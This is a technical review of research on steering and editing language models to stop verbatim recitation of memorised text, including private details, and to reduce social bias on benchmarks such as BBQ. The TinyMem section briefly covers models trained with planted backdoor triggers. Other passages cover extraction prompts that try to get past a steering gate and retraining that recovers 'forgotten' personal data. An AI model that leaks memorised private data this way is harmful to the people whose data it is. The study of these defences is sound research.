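Zou and colleagues' results are good evidence that their direction affects recitation in a way that an arbitrary disturbance does not. It is less clear that the direction represents memorisation, because famous quotations and GPT-4's imitations differ in at least four ways.

| What the direction may represent | Likely effect of subtracting it | A test that would help to tell |
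|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | The model stops reciting all kinds of text | Memorised text that isn't famous, such as software licences |
| Fame | The passage looks obscure to the model | Famous passages that the model can't recite |
| Style | The wording becomes plainer or more modern | Old and new passages, both memorised |
| Human authorship | The ending sounds more like GPT-4 | Obscure passages by human writers |

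Any of these could make a famous quotation come out wrong. Quotations and literary openings share all four differences, so the fact that each direction also worked on the other kind of text doesn't show which one is responsible. Zou and colleagues report that in their question-answering experiments, a small sample sometimes led their method to pick up superficial features, and the same could happen here.

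If the direction represents fame rather than memorisation, subtracting it may stop a model from reciting Shakespeare but not from reciting someone's phone number. Famous prose is a small part of what many models memorise. In Pythia-12B, Chen and colleagues classed 74% of the memorised sequences as code, mathematics or other strictly structured text and only 9% as free text. Free text made up a larger share, 48%, in the newer OLMo2-32B.

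*Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (Slonski, 2024) used a better contrast set. Slonski paired each passage that Pythia 1B had memorised with a similar one it had not, such as two real speeches of the same style and length. This removes the difference between human and machine authorship and much of the difference in style. The memorised passages included licences, manuals and disclaimers as well as famous texts. Slonski also labelled examples of repetition and fact retrieval as "not memorised", because some neurons that seemed to track memorisation tracked the model's certainty instead. With these precautions, a single neuron in layer 10 still separated memorised from other tokens with 99% accuracy.

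Slonski then tested whether suggesting that a text is famous could raise a memorisation probe's score, by putting "Here is a very famous speech" before speeches the model had not memorised. On a scale of 0 to 100, the score rose from 14 to 53 at layer 5. At layer 15, it rose only from 0 to 1.4, and the model's predictions hardly changed. A direction from an early layer may therefore partly represent the expectation of a famous text, while one from a later layer may represent memorisation more closely. We can't tell which description fits the direction Zou and colleagues used without knowing which layers they edited.

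An even cleaner contrast would compare how two models process the same passage when only one was trained on it. This would hold fame, style and authorship fixed. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) produces such a pair by continuing to train one partly trained model twice, with and without certain passages. A direction built this way could still reflect other differences between the two models, so it would need checking on passages that neither had seen. According to Slonski, that study also found that recitation is entangled with general language ability, which would make it hard to suppress recitation without some loss of that ability.

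### Did the edit spare factual knowledge?

Zou and colleagues tested one other ability, recalling the years of well-known historical events. Accuracy fell only from 97.2% to 96.2% after they subtracted the memorisation direction. They suggest that the direction therefore corresponds to rote recitation rather than knowledge of the world.

The test gives little confidence that the edit spares factual recall. The two percentages fit a difference of one answer in a set of 106 events. With so few events, it is hard to rule out a true loss of about 5% of the correct answers, and a loss of that size could account for much of the fall in recitation. If an edit spoiled 5% of tokens, about 54% of 12-token endings would survive. That is very close to the 53% of exact completions (47.6/89.3) that survived subtraction of the quotation vector. The results are therefore compatible with an edit that harms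 recitation and factual recall equally at each token, and appears selective only because a quotation has more tokens than a date.

The questions were also easy, since the model got nearly all of them right. The dates of famous events appear in many contexts in training data, so these facts may survive an edit that destroys rarer ones. Zou and colleagues do not report date accuracy for the shuffled vectors either.

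The effect of subtracting a "memorisation direction" depends on what "memorisation" means. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) subtracted the average hidden state for questions that need recall, such as the capital of the USA, from the average for questions that need reasoning, such as a sum. Pushing four models towards the recall end of this direction improved their answers to factual questions. Subtracting memorisation in this sense would probably harm the factual knowledge that Zou and colleagues hoped to preserve. Measuring the cosine between this direction and Zou and colleagues' direction in the same model would show how far they overlap.

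A better test would include facts of varying rarity, answers as long as the quotations, and questions about the quotations themselves, such as who said them. It could also put the full quotation in the prompt and ask the model to copy it. An edit that acts on memory should leave copying intact. Slonski's results suggest that recall from memory and copying can be separated. When exact copies of a memorised speech appeared earlier in the text, the memorisation reading at layer 15 fell from 99 to 41, while a separate reading for repetition rose from 2.5 to 100.

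### What a decisive comparison would hold fixed

Researchers would have to test both kinds of edit on the same model, at the same layers and tokens, with the same prompts. They would also have to match the damage the edits do, for example by setting each vector's strength so that perplexity on ordinary text rises by 5%. Repeating the comparison at several levels of damage would show whether the memorisation direction keeps its advantage as the edits get stronger.

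Besides random directions, the controls should include vectors made by the same method from pairs that don't differ in memorisation, such as two sets of synthetic quotations. By luck alone, the memorisation vector would have a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2%, of suppressing recitation more than all of 50 such controls. The test passages should include memorised text that isn't famous.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar control in very small models. Their method builds its edit from the tokens that the model predicts much better than a reference model, which has seen the passages less. For the control, they built the same edit from tokens without this advantage. In a model that recited all its target passages, the control reduced recitation to 50% and the proper edit reduced it to zero. Perplexity rose from 58 to 65 with the control and to 63 with the proper edit. So a large part of the reduction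 did not require the right tokens, but using them eliminated the remaining recitation without raising perplexity further. In a second setting, where the model initially recited 18% of the passages, the control raised recitation to 47%, while the proper edit reduced it to zero.

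## Can the correction be confined to the words being recited?

A fixed steering vector changes the hidden state at every token, including tokens where the model isn't reciting. Gated Subspace Steering, the method that Zhang and colleagues used in those very small models, adds a gate that should open only during recitation. It needs two directions in the space of hidden states, a probe direction that determines which tokens to edit and a separate steering vector that determines how their hidden states change.

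### Finding the recited tokens

Building these directions requires examples of tokens that the model is probably reciting. Zhang and colleagues find them by comparing the target model with a reference model that has seen the same text less often or never. The signal at each token is

ω = log(probability under the target model) − log(probability under the reference model)

where both models see the same earlier tokens. Suppose the training data contained the sentence "You can reach Dana on 555 0142". After "You can reach Dana", the target might give "on" a probability of 50% and the reference 40%, so the signal is log(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.2. For the digits, the reference can only guess, which gives each one a probability of about 10%. If the target has memorised the number and gives each digit 99%, the signal is log(0.99/0.1) ≈ 2.3. The phone number therefore stands out from the ordinary words around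 it.

A positive signal alone is weak evidence of recitation, because a target that has simply learned more than the reference will predict many tokens better. Across 12 settings, 47–94% of positions had a positive signal. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure how concentrated the signal is. The top 10% of positions held 30–89% of the positive signal. If the signal varied around zero in a bell curve, the top 10% would hold about 44%, so only the higher figures are striking.

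With a good reference, the signal is much more useful than the target's confidence alone. In one exploratory test, a confidence threshold that caught 90% of the exposed text also flagged 16.5% of text that was predictable but not in the training data, while the signal flagged none of that text. But the signal stops being useful when the reference was also trained on the passages. As Zhang and colleagues increased the reference's exposure, the probability that a memorised sequence scored above a non-memorised one fell from 92% to 49%, which is no better than chance.

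For Pythia-2.8B, an open model with public training data, the references were early versions of the same model, saved 2,000 to 10,000 steps into its 143,000-step training run. They had missed most of the model's general training as well as most of its exposure to the memorised passages, so the signal must mix recitation with ordinary learning.

### From the signal to an edit

Let h be the hidden state at a high-signal token, and let g be the gradient there, which gives the rate at which the log-probability of the recited text rises as each entry of h increases. For a probe u and a steering vector v, subtracting (u·h)v from h lowers that log-probability by about (u·h)(g·v). The average drop over high-signal tokens is

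average of (u·h)(g·v) = uᵀMv, where M = average of hgᵀ

The method looks for the u and v that make this as large as possible. Without a limit on u, however, it could choose a probe that reads high on all text, and the gate would open constantly. The constraint therefore fixes the probe's mean squared reading on low-signal tokens:

maximise uᵀMv, subject to uᵀΣu = 1 and |v| = 1, where Σ = average of hhᵀ over low-signal tokens

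Therefore, at most a fraction 1/ε² of these low-signal tokens can have a reading larger than ε in either direction. With a threshold of ε = 3, that is at most 11%. This bound is guaranteed only for the text used to build the edit.

To solve the problem, the method whitens the hidden states, rescaling them so that low-signal tokens have the same average squared reading in every direction. It adds a small constant to the diagonal of Σ for stability, factors the result as LLᵀ, and computes L⁻¹M. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into pairs of directions, ranked by how strongly the matrix links them. The second direction in the top pair is v, and the first becomes u after the method undoes the rescaling.

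A toy case with two-entry hidden states shows why whitening matters. Suppose low-signal tokens have a mean square of 9 in the first entry and 1 in the second, so their typical sizes are 3 and 1. Suppose also that M links the first entry of h to the second entry of g with strength 6, and the second entry of h to the first entry of g with strength 4. The first link is stronger, but the entry it reads is often large on ordinary text. Dividing each strength by the typical size of the entry it reads gives 2 and 4, so the method picks u = (0, 1) and v = (1, 0), which means it reads the second entry and changes the first.

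The gated edit is

h′ = h − β(u·h)v if |u·h| > ε, otherwise h′ = h

where β is the steering strength. With β = 0.2 and ε = 3, the state (2, 5) becomes (1, 5), while (2, 1) stays as it is. In practice, Zhang and colleagues usually set ε at the level that 10% of readings on a calibration text exceed.

The derivation makes a case for the design but doesn't prove that the gated edit is the best one. It finds the best directions for a small edit applied at every token, and the gate comes afterwards. Zhang and colleagues also used the whitened version only in the smallest models. For Pythia and the larger Qwen model, they subtracted the low-signal matrix from the high-signal one and skipped the whitening. That version acts only on readings above the threshold and removes an amount proportional to the excess:

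h′ = h − β × (u·h − ε)/(u·v) × v

Here the denominator has a small minimum value to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. When u·v is above that minimum and β is 1, the edit lowers the reading exactly to the threshold.

### TinyMem

*Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* introduced TinyMem, a suite of small models trained to memorise part of their training data. Some memorised noise, meaning corrupted examples that follow no rule. Others contain backdoors, where a planted trigger produces a fixed output.

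The table compares several kinds of edit. Hard Concrete, from *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023), learns which neurons in the feed-forward blocks a memorised passage depends on, then switches them off. Balanced Subnet was the best method in the original TinyMem study. Each cell gives the share of sequences recited, then accuracy for the arithmetic models or perplexity for the language models.

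| Method | Arithmetic, noise | Arithmetic, backdoor | Language, noise | Language, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 34.6% / 97.0% | 99.4% / 96.8% | 17.6% / 57.7 | 100% / 58.5 |
| Hard Concrete (neuron removal) | 0% / 75.0% | 0% / 75.0% | 0% / 57.2 | 100% / 70.9 |
| Balanced Subnet (unlearning) | 0.7% / 92.0% | 0% / 92.0% | 0.8% / 57.1 | 0% / 71.9 |
| NPO (unlearning) | 0.6% / 27.3% | 0% / 4.9% | 0% / 229 | 0% / 858 |
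| LEACE (steering) | 0% / 74.1% | 0% / 77.8% | 13.2% / 65.6 | 100% / 65.1 |
| AlphaSteer (steering) | 24.3% / 97.0% | 0.9% / 61.2% | 0% / 64.3 | 0% / 76.1 |
| Gated Subspace Steering | 0% / 97.0% | 0% / 96.8% | 0% / 63.1 | 0% / 63.2 |

The gated edit stopped recitation in all four settings. It didn't reduce accuracy in arithmetic, but it raised perplexity on language by about 5 points. For memorised noise, Hard Concrete also stopped recitation and left perplexity slightly below its original level.

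One kind of further training, listed as "Both FT", also eliminated recitation everywhere. Its perplexity was lower than the gated edit's in both language settings (51.6 and 59.2), but its accuracy fell to 91.4% in the arithmetic backdoor test. The training took between 20 seconds and 28 minutes, while the gated edit took a few milliseconds, not counting the work of finding the directions.

Zhang and colleagues also removed the gate and applied the same correction at every token of the noisy language model. Recitation was zero with and without the gate, and perplexity was 2.4–4.1 points lower with it. In these models, the choice of directions was therefore enough to stop recitation, and the gate modestly reduced the damage.

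### Pythia

Pythia models are a more realistic test than TinyMem models because they memorised passages during ordinary training, rather than passages that researchers had planted. Zhang and colleagues gave the models 32 tokens from each of 1,632 sequences and checked whether they reproduced the next 40 exactly.

| Method | Recited, 2.8B | Perplexity, 2.8B | Recited, 6.9B | Perplexity, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
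| No edit | 52.9% | 21.8 | 89.3% | 19.5 |
| Hard Concrete (neuron removal) | 44.6% | 21.4 | 87.6% | 17.6 |
| Activations (neuron removal) | 14.5% | 24.4 | 30.3% | 18.3 |
| Durable (unlearning) | 6.9% | 35.5 | 14.7% | 23.3 |
| Balanced Subnet (unlearning) | 5.9% | 31.5 | 86.7% | 17.2 |
| Gated Subspace Steering | 6.9% | 28.3 | 7.0% | 29.2 |

In the 2.8B model, gated steering suppressed recitation about as well as the strongest alternatives and did less damage. It also gave the lowest recitation rate in the 6.9B model, but raised perplexity by half, or 10 points. Durable, which targets the weights identified as responsible for the memorised text, left twice as much recitation but raised perplexity by only 4 points. The Activations method, which removes the neurons that contribute most during recitation, cut recitation by two-thirds without raising perplexity.

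Several edits lowered the 6.9B model's perplexity, which is odd for methods that remove parts of a model, so small differences in perplexity deserve little weight. The table also leaves out other steering methods and NPO.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the edit does more harm in Pythia because the text to forget is not clearly separated from the text to retain. The early reference models may also contribute. If the signal marks ordinary learning as well as recitation, the edit will suppress some of both.

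### Where the gate opens

Even if only 10% of ordinary tokens can open the gate, it still affects most passages, because each passage has many tokens. In a separate test on Pythia-2.8B, the gate opened at least once in 97% of memorised passages, but also in 78% of random passages that the model did not recite. In those random passages, the edit turned a correct prediction into a wrong one at 5.8% of tokens. It also corrected some wrong predictions, so accuracy fell by only 1.6 percentage points.

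In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the gate open only at tokens they already knew to be part of a verbatim match. The model recited 9.7% of the passages, compared with 8.5% under the normal gate, but perplexity fell from 24.7 to 22.4, almost the same as the unedited model's. A gate that confined the edit to recited words could therefore avoid most of the rise in perplexity while giving up very little suppression. Such a gate is hard to build because it must recognise those words while the model runs, without the training text to check against.

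Requiring two consecutive tokens above the threshold makes the gate more selective. In Pythia-2.8B, this two-token gate opened in 50% of the random passages instead of 78%. The original gate cut recitation of the next 20 tokens by 52 percentage points, and the stricter gate cut it by 49.

It did not transfer well to Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model that Zhang and colleagues trained further on repeated text. For the three document tests, they used 150 documents per field and copied each document eight times. For the tests on personal records, they mixed 100 fictional people's contact details into a set of maths problems. The table shows results at the highest strength they tested with both gates, except for maths answers, where the strength was lower. Utility is perplexity on other documents in the first three rows and accuracy on new maths problems in the rest.

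| Memorised text | Recited: no edit | One-token gate | Two-token gate | Utility: no edit | One-token gate | Two-token gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 91.3% | 2.7% | 60.0% | 1.09 | 20.9 | 1.77 |
| Finance | 93.3% | 5.4% | 56.4% | 1.10 | 22.5 | 1.78 |
| Academic abstracts | 91.9% | 9.4% | 47.7% | 1.46 | 3.01 | 1.81 |
| Maths answers | 99.7% | 53.8% | 84.8% | 98.2% | 77.7% | 94.0% |
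| Personal records, 3 copies | 77% | 1% | 35% | 61.0% | 22.0% | 46.7% |
| Personal records, 8 copies | 100% | 84% | 100% | 60.0% | 47.3% | 57.0% |

In healthcare and finance, the one-token gate almost eliminated recitation but made the model about 20 times worse at predicting other documents. The two-token gate reversed most of this damage but also brought back more than half of the recitation.

The perplexity figures may exaggerate the damage. A value of 1.09 means that the model predicted the next token almost perfectly, which is implausible for unfamiliar text. It had probably nearly memorised the comparison documents too, so some of the rise to 20.9 may come from suppressing recitation rather than from damage to other abilities. Nor are these documents an independent test, because Zhang and colleagues used them to build the edit. The maths scores, which don't have the memorisation problem,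 also fell sharply.

On maths answers, the one-token gate opened at least once in every solution, memorised or new, so whether it opened did not distinguish the two. Perhaps the probe had learned to recognise the format of a worked solution. Records that appeared only once in training give more evidence of poor targeting. The unedited model never recited any of them in full, but the edit still cut its maths accuracy from 60% to 34%.

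A weaker one-token gate can be a better compromise between recitation and perplexity than a two-token gate. It left 36% of academic abstracts recited with a perplexity of 1.83, while the two-token gate in the table left 48% recited with almost the same perplexity. In healthcare, a higher threshold and a tenth of the strength reduced recitation to 23% with a perplexity of 2.02.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the one-token gate with unlearning methods in two smaller models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. They measured how far each method could reduce recitation while keeping at least 90% of the model's utility. On maths, the gate reduced recitation the most, by 34% and 35%, compared with about 25% for the best alternative. On dialogue, it reduced recitation by 48% and 51%, while the best unlearning methods reduced it by 96% and 82%. The gate therefore has no general advantage over changing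 the weights.

### Is the text gone or only withheld?

Gated Subspace Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so the memorised text is still in the model. Anyone who has the weights can switch off the gate and recover the text. Withholding the text may be enough for a company that keeps its weights private, as long as users can't find a prompt that gets past the gate.

The evidence on this point is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues list several extraction prompts that succeeded much less often after steering, but they list only cases where steering helped. In another test, they gave the model eight attempts at each passage. Steering greatly reduced partial overlap with the training text, but the model produced no exact matches with or without steering, so the test can't show whether steering prevents exact extraction.

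Near copies, which are close in meaning to the memorised text but not identical to it, are harder to suppress than exact ones. In Pythia-2.8B, a weak edit more than halved exact recitation but made near copies somewhat more common. Stronger edits reduced both.

Such paraphrases can still leak private data. Satvaty and colleagues describe entity-level memorisation, in which a model given some details from a training example supplies others linked to them. They cite evidence that email addresses and phone numbers are easier to extract this way than postal addresses.

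### Does a memorised passage have a location?

Removing a passage permanently means changing the weights that store it. This would be simplest if each passage had its own small set of weights. Chang and colleagues tested whether existing methods can find such a set. They trained a random 1% of a model's feed-forward neurons to store a new sentence, so they knew which neurons the methods should find. In Pythia-6.9B, the Hard Concrete method found 37% of these neurons when it could select 1% of all feed-forward neurons, and 76% when it could select 5%. Random guessing would have found 1% and 5%.

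A further test used passages that the model had memorised in ordinary training, whose true location in the model is unknown. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete selected for a passage lowered the model's accuracy on that passage's tokens by 58 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for random neurons. Accuracy on other memorised passages also fell, by 15 points, so the selected neurons were important for the target passage but not specific to it.

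The spillover affected passages with related content. In GPT2-XL, an older model, removing one postal address damaged the model's memory of other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible affected one another. Chang and colleagues suggest that the method may be too imprecise to isolate a passage, or that models may store related passages in shared neurons, which would make perfect separation impossible. The researchers also found that removing neurons across many layers erased a passage more effectively than removing the same number from almost any single layer. The exception was a very early layer, where the removal damaged memorised passages in general.

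Stoehr and colleagues also found memorisation spread over many layers of GPT-Neo 125M, with the lower layers contributing more than they did for other text. One attention head in an early layer stood out. It attends mainly to rare, distinctive words, such as "Washington" or "Subscribe", which may help the model identify the passage. Even so, removing memorised passages without changing the model's other outputs was difficult, and overwriting them with alternative continuations was harder than suppressing them.

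Some recited passages may have no special storage. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) analysed attention weights in three Pythia models and concluded that the models produce a significant share of extractable passages through their general ability to predict text. The study covers only one family of models and leaves out the feed-forward blocks. If its conclusion is right, removing these passages from the weights would also remove some of the ability to predict ordinary text.

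*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that changing a model's weights can also merely withhold information without removing it. The researchers trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of fictional people, updating only randomly chosen weights. They therefore knew exactly which weights held the details and could check whether an unlearning method changed those weights. Their score is the probability that the method changed a randomly chosen weight from this set more than a randomly chosen weight outside it, so 0.5 means no targeting.

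The researchers tested three unlearning methods on the 1B model's email addresses, and none scored much above 0.5. SimNPO, a later version of NPO, scored highest at 0.515, even though the model's outputs suggested that it had forgotten the addresses almost completely. The researchers also built a comparison method that was given the right weights in advance and changed only those. It scored 0.915.

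The researchers then trained the edited models on other people's details and prompted them up to 200 times for each "forgotten" person. Many email addresses came back from models edited with AlphaEdit or MemFlex, and some from those edited with SimNPO. The method for which the right weights were already identified leaked the fewest. For phone and driver's licence numbers, however, SimNPO resisted the attack equally well, so precise targeting is not always necessary.

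Removal is easier in these models than in ordinarily trained ones, because the researchers confined the details to known weights from the start. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data should confine it to particular weights in advance, instead of trying to find it afterwards.

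## Can steering reduce social bias?

A social bias has no fixed wording that an edit can block, as a memorised passage does. The model also needs much of the information about people that the bias draws on to answer other questions correctly. A steered model may get a lower bias score because it treats groups more equally, because it declines to choose between people, or because it can no longer tell them apart.

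### One vector for several kinds of bias

Zou and colleagues built bias vectors from pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped statements in StereoSet. They subtracted only the race vector, because the race data were the best, in the middle layers of LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. The steered model also avoided some assumptions about gender and occupation, such as that "she" in a sentence must refer to the nurse. They concluded that the vector captures a more unified representation of bias.

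The edit also seemed harder to bypass than the model's safety training. The unsteered model tended to give cautious replies to questions about social groups, but adding "Answer as succinctly as possible" to the question could produce a biased one. The steered model's answers stayed unbiased with such instructions added. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often the edit works.

They did count results in one medical test, which asked for descriptions of patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

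| Model | Cases about women | Cases about Black women | Black women as a share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-13B | 97% | 60% | 62% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, steered | 55% | 13% | 24% |

Whether 13% is an improvement depends on what share of real sarcoidosis patients are Black women. Zou and colleagues cite a 2019 study as evidence that GPT-4's cases don't match real patients, but they give no rates for comparison. Sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans than white Americans, and somewhat more common among women than men. As a rough illustration, suppose that Black people make up 13% of a population and get the disease at three times the rate of everyone else, and that 60% of patients are women. Black people would then make up 31% of patients, and Black women about 19%.

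On these assumptions, the original model's 60% is about three times too high, and the steered model's 13% is a little low. The percentages are whole numbers, which would fit a sample of 100 cases. If that was the sample size, the standard error of the 13% figure is about 3 points, so the shortfall could be due to chance. In a country with few Black people, 13% would be too high.

Mentions of women and men levelled off at 50% each as the steering strength increased, which is what we would expect if the edit removed the model's association between the disease and sex. This doesn't mean that the model now reflects the real proportions of women and men with the disease, because the edit used no information about them. The main comparison also lacks a control that steers in a random direction.

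### Steering with 29 features

Anthropic ran a broader study on Claude 3 Sonnet in October 2024. It chose 29 sparse autoencoder features out of millions, mostly ones with labels related to social bias or politics, such as "age stereotypes", "gender bias awareness" and "political neutrality". It steered the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden states of the whole prompt, including the user's question. It measured general ability at nine steering strengths between −20 and 20.

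For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy changed little at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range. PubMedQA accuracy followed a similar pattern. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) gives an example of the effect of too much steering. The model was asked to complete a sentence beginning "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it gave six completions, five about a woman and one about a man. With the gender bias awareness feature at 5, it gave one completion, about a woman, and explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, it ignored the request and discussed the shortage of men in elementary teaching.

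Anthropic measured bias only at steering strengths between −5 and 5. Increasing the strength of the gender bias awareness feature across this range raised the BBQ score for gender bias by 10%. It also raised the score for age bias by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active in texts about age.

Two other features, "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance", were more promising. Strengthening either one tended to lower bias in all nine BBQ categories. Raising the strength of the multiple perspectives feature from 0 to 5 cut the age score by 17%, the disability score by 7% and the overall score by about 3%. Only the neutrality feature reduced accuracy on BBQ, and only slightly.

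Stable accuracy is encouraging, but the model may still be avoiding a choice, and Anthropic doesn't report accuracy separately for ambiguous and unambiguous questions, so its results don't rule this out.

The study compared steering with prompting only on multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. Raising a "pro-life, anti-abortion" feature from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion choices by 50 percentage points. Across five prompts that assigned the model different views on abortion, the share of anti-abortion choices ranged from 12.8% to 83.0%. Both methods had off-target effects. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration choices by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs changed them by only 3.9 points. Across the abortion prompts, the share of anti-immigration choices ranged from 16.3% to 51.5%. Prompting was therefore at least as powerful as steering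 on these questions and no more precise, but the study doesn't show whether a simple instruction to be fair would have lowered BBQ scores as much as the neutrality features did.

Anthropic lists further limits of the study. Multiple-choice tests cover little of what a model does, and 29 features are a tiny sample. The study did not include steering vectors built from contrast sets. It steered the question as well as the answer, which may have changed how the model understood the question. Anthropic concluded that feature steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

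### Why a feature's label does not give the direction of its effect

Strengthening the "gender bias awareness" feature made a model more biased, possibly because the feature makes gender more prominent without favouring either stereotypes or criticism of them. The label came from an automated method that summarised the texts on which the feature is active, and texts that discuss gender bias include both. In the nurse example, the steered model talked about gender more and also chose "she".

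There is also a mathematical reason. Let g be the gradient of the gap between the model's scores for the stereotyped answer and the other answer. For a small edit of strength α along a feature's direction d,

change in the gap ≈ α(g·d)

The label describes the inputs that activate the feature, but the sign of g·d depends on how later layers use the direction. Suppose d = (0.6, 0.8). On a question where g = (2, −1), g·d is 0.4, so strengthening the feature favours the stereotype. On another question where g = (1, −2), g·d is −1.0, so the same edit works against the stereotype. Researchers therefore have to measure whether an edit increases or reduces bias, separately for each kind of bias. Effects on other behaviours can be just as hard to predict, since *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that they are often asymmetric across 67 behaviours.

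### Vectors built from a bias benchmark

Contrast sets avoid the labelling problem because the researcher specifies which answer is better. Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (*Shifting Perspectives*, 2025) built eight vectors for Mistral 7B, one each for age, appearance, disability, gender, nationality, race, religion and socioeconomic status. Each vector was the first principal component of the activation differences within 300 pairs of BBQ examples. The examples in a pair differed only in the answer letter, with one letter giving a less stereotyped answer. They applied each vector in layers 13 and 14 and tuned its strength on separate questions.

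The table gives averages across categories. StereoSet results are combined scores, where 100 is ideal. CLEAR-Bias uses prompts designed to provoke stereotyped answers, and its figures are the percentage of answers that avoid stereotypes. Self-Debias generates several answers and prompts the model to identify which are free of bias.

| Method | BBQ accuracy | StereoSet | CLEAR-Bias | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
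| No edit | 52.1% | 70.6 | 68.5% | 50.7% |
| Prompt asking for fairness | 61.1% | 67.3 | 73.7% | 34.4% |
| Self-Debias | 55.4% | – | 70.1% | 41.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 58.4% | 79.4 | 70.7% | 27.3% |
| Steering | 65.0% | 71.6 | 76.8% | 46.8% |

Steering did best on BBQ and CLEAR-Bias and lowered MMLU scores the least. The exception was religion, where prompting and fine-tuning both did better than the steering vector on BBQ, and the vector lowered the StereoSet score from 87.6 to 83.5.

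The other methods may have been weak baselines. Fine-tuning brought MMLU close to the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the training was too aggressive. Surprisingly, one sentence asking for fair answers lowered an exam score by 16 points. A BBQ accuracy of 65% could mean 65% on both ambiguous and unambiguous questions, or 85% on ambiguous questions and 45% on the rest. In the second case, the model would have become much too reluctant to answer.

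Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) made a similar edit in *FairSteer*, but only when a linear classifier detects bias at the last token of the prompt. They trained the classifier to recognise hidden states that lead to a stereotyped answer, using BBQ questions along with MMLU questions as examples of unbiased behaviour. The edit adds a vector at that last token, in a single middle layer. The vector is the average difference in hidden states within 110 pairs of ambiguous BBQ examples, where one example in each pair ends with the letter for "not enough information" and the other with the letter for the stereotyped answer.

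They tested six models. In the table, each cell gives BBQ accuracy and then the bias score on ambiguous questions, multiplied by 100.

| Model | No edit | Vector without gate | Vector with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32.2% / 2.4 | 39.3% / 0.9 | 46.3% / 1.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 48.6% / 5.9 | 52.8% / 0.1 | 74.0% / −0.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.0% / 13.6 | 62.2% / 0.7 | 90.2% / 1.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.2% / 10.3 | 59.8% / 2.3 | 73.4% / 3.8 |

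The vector worked better with the gate. Without it, the vector gave Llama-3-8B an excellent bias score but reduced its accuracy by 9 points. With the gate, accuracy rose by 19 points and the bias score was almost as low, so a comparison of bias scores alone would have favoured the ungated vector.

These gains are partly due to the test setup, because the classifier's training examples and the main test came from the same 58,492 BBQ questions. The capability results have a similar weakness. MMLU accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points, but the classifier had been trained on MMLU examples to stay off for such questions. Accuracy also barely changed on two sets of science questions outside the training data, which is better evidence, although these are multiple-choice too.

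Results on other bias tests varied widely. On UnQover, another set of questions that can't be answered from the text, accuracy rose by 8–37 points. CrowS-Pairs checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to an altered version. The unsteered models did so in 68–71% of cases, and the edit reduced this by 0.4–1.5 points. When the models continued a biased passage, GPT-4's ratings of their bias, on a scale of 0 to 99, fell by 0.2–6.1 points. So the edit had large effects where the model could choose "cannot tell" and mostly small ones elsewhere. The gate may also have opened less often on ordinary text, since its training examples were all multiple-choice questions.

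Li, Fan and colleagues built a separate vector for each BBQ category and found that any two vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9, which they took as evidence that models encode fairness in much the same way across social groups. But every pair of examples also contrasted "not enough information" with naming a person, so the vectors may be similar because they all encode declining to choose. The classifiers were much more specific to their categories, with each 85–94% accurate on its own category but only 59–84% on the others.

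### Fairer answers or fewer answers?

In *Beyond Bias Scores*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility directly in five models with 28,824 BBQ questions in 11 categories. Their steering vector is the average difference between hidden states for stereotyped and other answers. The table shows five categories for Qwen2.5-7B. Only the ambiguous score depends on how often the model names anyone.

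| Category | Bias score, ambiguous | Bias score, unambiguous | Ambiguous questions where the model names someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | 0.420 → 0.071 | 0.066 → −0.005 | 91.5% → 81.5% |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.373 → 0.020 | 0.065 → 0.019 | 89.2% → 54.2% |
| Age | 0.344 → 0.101 | 0.007 → 0.027 | 97.9% → 65.2% |
| Nationality | 0.112 → 0.011 | −0.013 → −0.040 | 91.3% → 87.2% |
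| Religion | 0.075 → 0.072 | 0.017 → 0.075 | 84.5% → 48.5% |

The ambiguous score fell in all 11 categories, and the unambiguous score fell in eight. But a score improves only if it gets closer to zero. The unambiguous score improved in four categories and got worse in six.

The model also declined questions that it should have answered. Across six categories, steering changed 23.1% of answers to "unknown" on ambiguous questions and 20.8% on unambiguous ones, where "unknown" is always wrong. For religion, it changed 83.2% of answers on unambiguous questions to "unknown", and accuracy on those questions fell from 48.4% to 8.4%.

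The drop in the number of answers cannot fully explain the improvement on ambiguous questions. Dividing the score on these questions by the share where the model names someone shows how far those answers lean towards the stereotype. This lean fell from 0.42 to 0.04 for socioeconomic status and from 0.35 to 0.15 for age, but rose from 0.09 to 0.15 for religion.

Some of these falls may reflect damage to the model, because random answers don't lean either way. The edit was h′ = h − α(h·v)v with α = 8. An α of 1 would remove the component of h along v, but an α of 8 reverses that component and makes it seven times as large. In a separate capability test at this strength, the model's perplexity rose from 11.6 to 57.4, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 54.5% to 31.8%.

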